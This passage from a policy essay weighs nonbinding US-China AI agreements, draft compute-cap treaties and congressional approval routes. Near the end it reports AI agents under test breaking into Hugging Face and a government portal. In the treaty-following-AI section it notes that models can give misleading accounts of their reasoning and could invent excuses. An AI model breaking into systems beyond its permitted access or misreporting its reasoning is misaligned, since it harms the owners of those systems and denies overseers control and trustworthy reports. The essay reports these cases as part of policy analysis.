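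Two other analysts want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now, and would consider red lines only after the two countries had rebuilt some trust.

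An earlier report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is less restrictive about subject matter. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends official talks on military AI, a leaders' summit that covers AI, and more scientists in unofficial dialogues, with a role for national laboratories such as Sandia. If China is unwilling, the report suggests working with Britain and Japan instead.

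Events so far do not closely match any of these plans. The new incident channel is a step towards Triolo's crisis mechanism, but it has no published red lines. Pairing the AI dialogue with trade talks will also make it hard to keep the discussion technical.

### Whether nonbinding agreements lead to binding ones

Critics object that nonbinding agreements fail when they matter most, because each side keeps them only as long as it thinks they are worth keeping. Lipson recounts that in the last years of the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, European central banks had a tacit understanding not to exchange their large dollar holdings for gold. Germany and France abandoned it once they believed that the United States had stopped keeping its side of the bargain, which was to restrain inflation and avoid large external deficits.

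Supporters can reply that nonbinding agreements build the trust and experience that governments need before they make binding ones. This happened with warnings of nuclear accidents. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published nonbinding guidelines on what a country should tell others after a release of radioactive material. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout two days later. Governments then drew on the guidelines to write a binding treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. They adopted it five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later.

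The guidelines saved the drafters time, but the Soviet Union had not warned anyone despite them, and governments wanted a treaty only after a disaster. The speed of the drafting also shows that governments can draft a treaty quickly when they are frightened enough.

The Helsinki Accords of 1975 never became binding. In them, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most of Europe promised to respect borders and human rights. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew out of the accords, and half a century later it still rests on nonbinding agreements. Its members drafted a treaty in 2007 to give it legal status but never adopted it. Bradley and colleagues note that the accords nonetheless became a rallying point for dissidents in the Soviet bloc, and that many people regard them as an important cause of the Soviet Union's fall.

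Two cases are too few to show how often nonbinding agreements become binding law. An agreement on AI incidents would be more like the nuclear guidelines than Helsinki, because it would be narrow and technical and because a serious accident would give governments a strong reason to make it binding. But if the agreement was meant to prevent the first serious accident, making it binding afterward would be too late.

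## The case for a binding AI treaty

The case for nonbinding agreements is weakest for limits on how powerful AI systems may become, because a country that cheated in secret would gain an advantage over countries that complied. Supporters of a binding treaty want to deter cheating and to have the rules in force before the first serious accident.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If both countries promised to stop training more powerful models, and China secretly continued at its old pace for a year, China would end up five months ahead. The Chinese government, in turn, would fear that the United States was using the pause to extend its lead.

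A treaty could also constrain the companies that build AI, which a nonbinding agreement leaves free to carry on as before. The government would have a legal duty to make them comply, although Congress would usually have to pass a law first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer.

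Ratification itself can reassure a rival. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a country's promises are more credible when its legislature helps make them, because other governments can see whether the promises have support beyond the president. Winning 67 votes in the Senate takes time and favours, so a president who did not mean to keep the agreement would have less reason to try. A president whose country was deeply divided would probably fail. Senate approval of a strict limit on AI would therefore give Chinese negotiators evidence of American intent and domestic support that a presidential signature alone could not.

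How much other governments would learn from a Senate vote depends on what the treaty requires. Russia could learn little from the Senate's unanimous vote for the Moscow Treaty, because Bush had already decided to make the nuclear cuts. Ratification would also mostly reassure China rather than the United States. China's legislature rarely opposes the country's leaders, so Washington would learn much less from its approval.

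Even a ratified treaty might not restrain a great power. Finke assumes that nobody could switch off another country's AI development, and concludes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government needs a good reputation if it expects to keep trading and bargaining with others. If it expected superintelligence to free it from that need, it would have little to lose by cheating, whether or not its promise was binding. A binding treaty is therefore more likely to restrain a government tempted by a modest advantage than one that thinks it could win everything.

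### What the draft treaties contain

Most proposals limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and governments can count the chips needed because only a few suppliers make them.

Nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals that would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments have generally set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to define models with "systemic risk", and a 2023 order by Joe Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

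*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early full draft of an AI treaty. The draft would have banned AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and required developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. It would also have banned human-level AI, however little computing it needed. But governments would have reported their own chips and negotiated later over an agency to check the reports, so the ban could have taken effect before there were any inspectors. The treaty needed only two ratifications to take effect, and both could have come from countries with no AI industry.

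Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would set conditions on training large AI models rather than ban it. A company that wanted to train a model above a set amount of computing would face audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes, so of the proposed treaties, this one needs the fewest new institutions. But the institutes would need much greater powers, because the American and British ones have had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

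The plan also depends on tests that cannot yet prove a model safe. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. Officials could use a dangerous result to justify a pause, but they would find it harder to decide what to do if the tests revealed no danger.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Their draft is the most detailed and by far the strictest. It has three levels:

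- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans the training of new models.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a training run in writing before it starts.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ban would apply to training new models no larger than some already in wide use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

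To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every large group of AI chips and place it in a facility open to inspectors. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could easily break the lower limit but not the upper one.

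The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The draft would ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, but would not restrict specialised work such as drug discovery.

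In the United States, a ban on research would have to comply with the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. The closest precedent is the law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private person works it out. Scher and colleagues note that its constitutionality is unresolved. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

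The two full drafts differ most in how they would be enforced:

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Checking body | An agency, to be negotiated later | A technical body under a council of the United States and China |
| Penalties | None set, though governments must report suspects to the UN Security Council | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
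| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | No conditions given |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | 12 months |
| US ratification | Each country may "ratify, accept or approve"; no mention of the Senate | No procedure given |

Neither draft insists on an Article II treaty, so a president could try to join through an executive agreement instead.

The penalties in the later draft are weaker against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of its council, which can act only by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, and each country would keep its own spies and satellites.

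If China or the United States cheated, the other could resort to what the draft calls "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on data centres, seizure of chips and air strikes. A government that used them would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Neither country seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

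### How a country would leave

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other members agree. Exceptions include cases where the members meant to allow withdrawal or where circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke suggests that circumstances might have changed enough to allow withdrawal from an AI treaty if a country outside it came close to overtaking the members. Most governments would want a clearer right to leave before they gave up anything important.

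Scher and colleagues propose letting a country leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The formula comes from nuclear arms treaties, but the conditions on leaving are much harsher. During the 12 months, the departing country would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

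These terms are meant to stop a country from joining, building up its computing power and then leaving. But they would also require a country to disarm before leaving, even if it wanted to leave because its rival was cheating. A government in that position would probably ignore the terms, and one that foresaw the problem might never join.

Finke proposes four months' notice instead. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and has begun to build a data centre for them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that had to wait longer than that before it could legally respond might fall behind. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

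The one-year notice period gives the remaining members time to make sure that a departing country cannot race ahead, while the four-month period lets a member respond quickly to a threat from outside the treaty. Finke's figure also assumes that members cannot reliably see or prevent a build-up elsewhere and that construction will not get faster, and either assumption could prove wrong. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

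A treaty also needs a way to end once it has served its purpose. Finke examined eight existing accords, including the Paris Agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention and several nuclear treaties, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early. This gap may be acceptable for biological weapons, which few people hope to see permitted one day, but it matters more for AI because many supporters of a limit want development to resume once it is safe.

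Defining "safe" in advance is difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. Finke would postpone the question by applying the limits for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If governments still could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. If an extension needed everyone's consent, a government that wanted to resume development could wait and then refuse.

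### AI agents that obey a treaty

Governments might one day use AI to help enforce their treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse any action that would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for clauses that might apply and interpret them, using an arbitration body's rulings if necessary. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed.

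If a treaty forbade breaking into another member country's power grid, an AI agent built to follow the treaty would refuse an intelligence officer's order to do so. Governments could then rely less on intrusive inspections, which can expose their secrets. They would also lose the excuse that an agent broke the treaty without orders. An agent built only to serve its government might do that, and other countries could not tell whether an official was behind it.

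The scheme depends on agents that interpret treaties correctly and honestly. In a 2025 international law competition for students, AI-written submissions earned average to superior marks, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. AI systems have become much better at reasoning since then, but a more capable agent could also invent a more convincing excuse for doing what its government wanted.

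An agent's own account of its reasoning may be unreliable. The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify rules of customary international law, which arise from what states do and accept as law. The models described the right method, but further questions about how they had reached their answers showed that they had instead searched the general literature, including reports by nonprofits that do not count as evidence of such rules.

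There are also legal gaps. A clever agent might conclude that the treaty binds states but not software, so the text would have to name the agents it covers. It is unclear whether a country would be in breach if an agent it uses broke the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* favours treating the agent's actions as the state's own, under a broad reading of existing rules on state responsibility.

The proposal has two further limitations for a treaty on advanced AI. It covers agents that governments use, but private companies train most of the advanced models, so it would suit a ban on certain cyberattacks better than a limit on training. Each government would also have to confirm that the other's agents were following the treaty and that the other had no different agents, or people, doing the forbidden work. This would bring back much of the inspection problem the proposal was supposed to ease.

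The scheme also does not require binding law. Governments could name a nonbinding agreement as the text their agents must obey. The agents would then treat the agreement as law, even though their governments could legally break it.

### Whether the Senate would agree

Any of these plans would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate to become an Article II treaty, and the disability rights convention fell short with 61 votes. The draft by Scher and colleagues would be far harder to pass than that convention, because it would end the American lead in AI, restrict research and let Chinese inspectors veto training runs in American data centres.

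Critics add that the text would be out of date by the time the Senate voted. The draft is already becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues relied on limiting training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing AI systems could speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. They warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would also need more invasive controls on how people use existing models. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

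Supporters reply that a severe AI incident could change senators' votes. Senators can move quickly when they are alarmed, as they did when they approved Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO, but that vote did not restrict a major American industry.

The incident would also have to be bad enough to win over dozens of reluctant senators but still leave time to act. Scher and colleagues themselves argue that governments must stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. The possibility of such an incident is therefore a better reason to draft a treaty in advance than to expect the Senate to approve it in time.

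Supporters have a stronger answer to the concern that a treaty would become outdated. A treaty can put its numbers and technical definitions in annexes, which officials can change without renegotiating the whole treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

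The Montreal Protocol shows that the United States will accept a version of this. Its members can speed up the phase-out of gases already on its lists without ratifying anything new. Adding a new group of gases takes a formal amendment, which is why the Kigali Amendment had to go to the Senate. An AI treaty could likewise let officials lower a limit on computing but require a new vote before they regulated something else, such as the everyday use of AI models.

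Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese members of the council could amend even the main articles by agreeing between themselves. Senators who approved the treaty would give up their say over later versions, and many would probably refuse. Changes made abroad also might not bind American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's members made after ratification about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce.

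Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and sketch a path that starts with nonbinding steps. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after taking these steps. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the new channel for AI incidents fit the early part of this path, but neither government has publicly promised to announce training runs in advance.

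## The case for AI agreements approved by Congress without a treaty vote

The president can seek approval for a binding AI agreement through an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress, as presidents do with big trade agreements, instead of the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. This choice can decide whether an agreement is approved. In 1993 the Senate passed the law that put NAFTA into effect by 61 votes to 38. The disability rights convention got the same vote in 2012 but failed because it was a treaty.

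### Hathaway's argument

Hathaway (2008) argues in *Treaties' End* that nearly every agreement the United States makes as a treaty should instead go to both houses of Congress for approval. She found no consistent reason why some agreements, such as those on human rights, go only to the Senate while others, such as free trade agreements, usually go to both houses. She traces the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties to a bargain of the 1780s. Southern states feared that the new government would give up navigation rights on the Mississippi in return for trade terms that mainly helped the North, and they wanted a veto.

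She argues in part that approval by Congress is more democratic than a treaty vote. The House has no vote on a treaty, and by her calculation senators from states with about 8 percent of the population can block one. By 2008 the Senate had voted down 21 treaties, 12 of which had majority support. Another 48 were waiting for a vote, the oldest since 1949, because the president cannot force one.

Hathaway also argues that an agreement approved by law is more reliable, since a president cannot repeal the law alone. She limits this claim to agreements that Congress approves after negotiations end. In her view, authority that Congress gives in advance is no substitute for a treaty.

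Some people defend the two-thirds rule by arguing that an international commitment can bind later majorities, so a large majority should have to consent to it. Hathaway replies that treaties are less permanent than they assume, because Congress can override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later law.

Her argument is stronger for an agreement on advanced AI, because even an Article II treaty would usually need a law to make companies comply, and the House would have to vote on that law. Without that law, the Senate's consent may achieve nothing. In 1992 the Senate approved a convention on shipping hazardous waste, but the United States never ratified it because Congress did not pass the law needed to carry it out.

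### Whether some subjects belong to the Senate

Some constitutional lawyers think Congress cannot approve certain agreements through ordinary legislation, however large the majorities. As Hathaway recounts, Laurence Tribe argued in the 1990s that the Treaty Clause is the only way to approve them. On his view, NAFTA and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization should both have gone to the Senate as treaties. Most scholars disagree, and a court that accepted his view would cause great disruption because so many important agreements now rest on ordinary legislation.

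Yoo (2001), in *Laws as Treaties*, offers a narrower objection. He thinks an agreement must go to both houses if its subject is within Congress's lawmaking powers, but must be a treaty if its subject is outside those powers or is one the president and Congress both control. In his view, arms control requires a treaty. His theory would probably require the president to use ordinary law for a limit on commercial AI training, because Congress can regulate interstate business. If the same limit covered the Pentagon's own models, he might well want a treaty.

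Peter Spiro would decide whether an agreement needs a treaty vote by looking at which route the president and Congress have used for its subject in the past. Past practice gives little guidance for AI, because the United States has never ratified an agreement that limits it.

Hathaway's own short list of subjects that need a treaty includes giving up American territory, extraditing American citizens, and anything else beyond Congress's powers. She thinks Yoo reads those powers too narrowly. The courts may never settle the argument. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty, calling this a political question.

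Senators have their own reasons to object, because approving an agreement without a treaty vote takes away a power that only they have. In 1976 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on a resolution stating that agreements with significant political, military or economic commitments should come to the Senate as treaties. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements limiting American arms in a militarily significant way should also be treaties. Such a declaration does not change the law, but a president who ignored it could lose votes needed for an AI agreement.

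### How Congress has done it before

The best precedent for Congress approving an agreement after it is signed is the nuclear Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May, on the same day as an agreement on missile defences. Nixon sent the missile defence agreement to the Senate as a treaty, but he sent the Interim Agreement to both houses, which approved it by huge majorities. It took effect in October, a little over four months after the signing.

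The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, so Congress approved it with an added request, proposed by Senator Henry Jackson, that any future treaty not set lower limits for the American side. The case shows that Congress can approve limits on the most important weapons of both the United States and a rival without a treaty vote. It is weaker evidence that Congress would do so over strong opposition, since the agreement would easily have passed as a treaty too.

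Congress sets the terms for agreements on civilian nuclear power in advance. The Atomic Energy Act lists conditions that an agreement must meet before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel under it. For example, the other country must accept safeguards and promise not to use the material for weapons. The president negotiates an agreement and submits it to Congress, and it takes effect after Congress has been in session for 90 days unless Congress has passed a law against it. If the agreement doesn't meet all the conditions, Congress normally has to vote for it.

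The United States has used this procedure with China. Barack Obama submitted a new nuclear cooperation agreement to Congress on 21 April 2015, and it took effect on 29 October without a vote of approval in either house. Congress had let an earlier agreement take effect in 1985 but attached conditions on exports, and no president certified that China had met them until 1998.

A waiting period gives Congress little power to block an agreement. Congress once wrote laws that let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. To stop a nuclear agreement now, Congress has to pass a law that the president will almost certainly veto, then override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023) describes laws that require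 a waiting period, known as "report-and-wait" laws, as one of several special disclosure rules. Molly Nixon wants Congress to use them more widely because they at least let members see an agreement before it takes effect.

Congress can also leave an agreement nonbinding and enforce its terms through a domestic law. It did this for conflict diamonds, which rebel groups in Africa sold to pay for wars. Under the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding scheme that began in 2003, governments certify that shipments of rough diamonds are free of conflict diamonds, and they trade rough diamonds only with other members. In April 2003 Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which banned imports and exports of rough diamonds outside the scheme. Dealers who break the ban can face fines and prison, although international law does not require the United States to keep the ban in place.

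The ban on trade with countries outside the scheme gave diamond-producing countries a strong reason to join. But the scheme defined conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels, so neither it nor the American law that enforced it did much about governments that used violence to control their own mines. Congress also took some time to pass the law. The House passed an earlier version in 2001, but the Senate did not.

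A similar law on AI could require American companies to obey a limit on computing set by a nonbinding agreement, and could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that did not apply the same limit. Unlike the diamond law, it would need a clause freeing American companies from the limit if China broke it.

The remaining design combines a binding framework with nonbinding details. Harold Koh calls this "layered cooperation", a term Bradley and colleagues cite. The Paris Agreement, for example, has binding duties to report and nonbinding national targets that governments revise every few years. In an AI agreement, the framework could require countries to declare large data centres and admit inspectors, and could grant the inspectors legal immunities. A nonbinding annex would contain the computing limit and the technical definitions.

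The drawback is that the most important number, the limit itself, would be in the annex, which would have no legal force. Congress could partly fix this by directing an American agency to turn each version of the annex into a rule for companies. Companies would then be legally required to comply, even though neither government would have a legal duty to the other. Opponents would object that officials meeting with China were writing American law, so Congress might want to require a waiting period before any loosening of the limit took effect.

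### The law on limiting armaments

Nixon went to Congress in 1972 partly because of a 1961 law, codified at *22 U.S.C. § 2573*. It bars the government from using any Act to "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant way, unless the president makes a treaty or Congress passes a further law authorising the limit. This supports the case for using ordinary law, because Congress treated a law as an alternative to a treaty for arms control, the subject on which the Senate's claim is strongest.

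The Justice Department similarly concluded in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) that Congress can authorise the president to change the country's duties, even under an existing arms control treaty, without a treaty vote in the Senate.

Whether a limit on AI would fall under the section depends on what counts as an armament. The same chapter, in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds", which does not settle whether an AI model is one. Three cases seem to call for different answers:

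- A ban on AI systems that choose and attack targets would almost certainly be covered, because those systems are weapons.
- A limit on all training, including the Pentagon's, would probably be covered if it stopped the armed forces from building systems they wanted.
- A limit on private companies alone would probably not be covered, because it would regulate a civilian industry.

The last answer is the weakest. The Pentagon uses commercial models, and a model that finds weaknesses in software can help with a cyberattack, so an opponent could argue that a limit on American companies is in effect a limit on American arms. A cautious president would ask Congress for a law anyway, and would probably need one to control the companies.

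A nonbinding limit would probably fall outside the section, since it does not "obligate" the country to do anything. Jimmy Carter's administration set a precedent for this in 1977, when the Interim Agreement was about to expire. It announced that the United States intended to keep to the agreement's limits as long as the Soviet Union did. It did not get a new law first, because it regarded the announcement as a statement of policy.

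### A computing cap sent through each route

Suppose that the United States and China agree to a two-year ban on anyone in either country training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The president could bring the agreement into effect in several ways. The table assumes that every member votes. For an ordinary law, it lists 60 Senate votes because that many are normally needed to end a filibuster, a prolonged debate meant to block a vote.

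| Route | House votes | Senate votes | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty, then a law to control companies | 218 for the law | 67 for the treaty, 60 for the law | Nine months or more, with no deadline |
| Law approving the finished agreement | 218 | 60 | About four months if Congress is willing, with no deadline |
| The same law under a "fast track" | 218 | 51 | Up to 90 days of session |
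| Authority in advance, with a waiting period | None | None | About six months |
| Nonbinding agreement, then a law to control companies | 218 for the law | 60 for the law | None for the agreement, no deadline for the law |

The estimates of delay come from the Moscow Treaty, the Interim Agreement, the rules for trade agreements and the 2015 nuclear agreement with China. All of them are probably too short for an AI agreement. Congress had no reason to hurry over nuclear exports, but it also had no large industry pressing it to reject an agreement.

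Congress has no fast track or waiting period for AI agreements. The hard part would be passing a law to create one, which would take 218 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate. That law would also have to contain the powers over companies. Once it existed, the president could use the procedure for a second agreement or for a stricter version of the first, which would matter if the limit had to change every year.

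A treaty would require nearly everything an ordinary law does, plus the votes of seven more senators. Democrats and their independent allies hold 47 seats until the new Senate meets in January 2027. If all of them supported the cap, it would need 13 Republican votes to pass as a law and 20 to pass as a treaty.

Chinese negotiators might still prefer a treaty because the larger majority behind it would reassure them. But a law that controlled AI companies from the first day would be more useful to them than a treaty that still needed such a law.

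### What members of Congress have proposed

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department would have to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

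Directing a president to pursue agreements does not by itself give permission to conclude them. Presidents have long maintained that Congress cannot order them to negotiate, and a president who did negotiate would still need Congress to approve the result, unless the final bill gave authority in advance. When the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its level of support was unclear. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, called for a "more measured approach" while praising the sponsors.

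Another bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has a title on voluntary standards, testing tools and international cooperation. This is the kind of technical cooperation that the United States already carries out through nonbinding agreements. No prominent bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to either authorize a president in advance to make a binding agreement limiting AI or create a fast track for approving one.

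Other members have written letters instead. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's summit with Donald Trump in Washington, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on guardrails for AI. They wanted technical means of verifying it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. A group of House Democrats had sent a similar appeal for AI diplomacy a few days earlier, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The letters show some demand for an agreement, but they don't show any Republican support, which either route would require.

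### Whether Congress would be any easier than the Senate

Critics doubt that skipping the treaty vote would avoid the main obstacle, disagreement within Congress, because a Congress that cannot agree on AI rules for American companies is unlikely to approve rules negotiated with China. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) gave a federal AI standard "long odds," even though the White House was asking for one. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

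Some past cases support the critics. The nuclear test ban treaty received only 48 votes in the Senate in 1999, so it would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases, but the Senate never voted on it.

The filibuster seems to have removed much of the advantage, judging by Hathaway's own figures. She ranked the senators of 2005–2006 from most liberal to most conservative on a scale from −1 to 1. The 51st senator scored about 0.22, the 60th about 0.34 and the 67th about 0.43. Needing 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, instead of 51, therefore covers more than half of the ideological distance between the 51st senator and the 67th, whose vote decides a treaty. Hathaway accepts that the gap has narrowed, but answers that in a polarised Senate "seven votes are hardly a trivial additional hurdle".

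Hathaway's supporters can add that the filibuster is only a Senate rule. A majority of senators could abolish it for laws, or exempt one kind of agreement from it, as Congress did for trade. Removing the two-thirds rule for treaties would require a constitutional amendment. Hathaway's *Presidential Power over International Law* (2009) proposes a wider fast track, so that Congress could approve other kinds of agreement more quickly. But Congress has to keep renewing the trade version, and let it lapse in 2021.

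The filibuster can also protect an agreement when Congress has to vote to stop it. A 2015 law gave Congress time to review the nuclear deal with Iran and the option of rejecting it. That September, senators voted 58 to 42 in favor of advancing a resolution of disapproval, but they needed 60 votes, so the deal survived with the support of a minority. A review period for AI agreements could work the same way, though many members would refuse to create one for that reason.

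Congress can also attach a measure that would fail on its own to a bill that is likely to pass. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in the Congressional Record's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022), called writing a separate law for each agreement "a difficult, uncertain, and time-consuming endeavor". The committee's own reform of the Case Act became law as part of the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Authority to negotiate on AI could pass the same way, especially if its sponsors kept it narrow and presented it as a security measure.

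This is a good answer for a modest law, such as a procedure for approving agreements on testing or incident warnings. It is much less convincing for a cap on training, because Congress would notice a provision in a defence bill that could halt the largest American AI companies. Avoiding a treaty vote lowers the number of senators a president has to persuade to support a cap, but the president would still need some from the other party.

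## The case against new international agreements on AI

Some opponents of AI agreements would object even if Congress were ready to approve one. They argue that limits would make the United States lose its lead in AI, that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, or that international bodies should not regulate AI at all. All three arguments count against a shared limit on training, but they are much weaker against a hotline for AI accidents.

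### American leadership

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that the world is safer if the United States stays ahead in AI. In their view, the countries that control AI will gain military and economic power, which will give them influence over how everyone else uses the technology. If American companies slowed down, China could take the lead and spread its norms on privacy and free expression. McBride and Thierer also expect governments to break their promises when their security is at stake. They think agreements will never restrain authoritarian countries, and that limits would therefore mainly hold back the United States.

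A limit could erode the American lead even if nobody cheated. If both countries accepted a cap at the level American companies have reached today, the Americans would have to stop at once, while China could legally continue until it had closed the seven-month gap that Finke estimates. A pause that froze each country at its current level would preserve the lead, but that would make China less likely to accept it.

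McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety "wise" and oppose "formally binding constraints". But their reasoning has little to do with whether an agreement is legally binding. A nonbinding cap on AI development would slow American companies as much as a treaty would, for as long as they followed it, although the United States could drop it more easily if China cheated. A binding duty to warn other governments about an escaped model would hardly slow anyone. Their argument is therefore a good reason to resist limits on development, binding or not, but not a reason to refuse the new US–China channel for AI incidents.

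Rivals can also cooperate on some dangers while competing on everything else. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States and China also share an interest in stopping the most capable AI models from causing a catastrophe. But he doubts that either will give up AI tools with military or intelligence value, such as systems that find unknown ways into an enemy's computers.

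The value of a lead in AI depends partly on whether any country can win the race. Werbach describes the Trump administration as treating AI as a race that one country can win, whereas the Biden administration thought a country could lead without ever winning. If AI soon speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls away permanently, a delay of a few months could be very damaging. If the follower keeps catching up, a seven-month lead gives the United States some influence but does little to protect it from its own accidents or China's.

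In one respect, the events of 2026 support McBride and Thierer's argument. An American company built Claude Mythos, the model that finds hidden weaknesses in software, so the US government could restrict foreign access to it. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government would have decided whether to restrict access.

But being ahead did not keep American companies' systems under control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government portal, and other companies later reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). American leadership may still be better for safety than Chinese leadership, but it is not enough to ensure safety.

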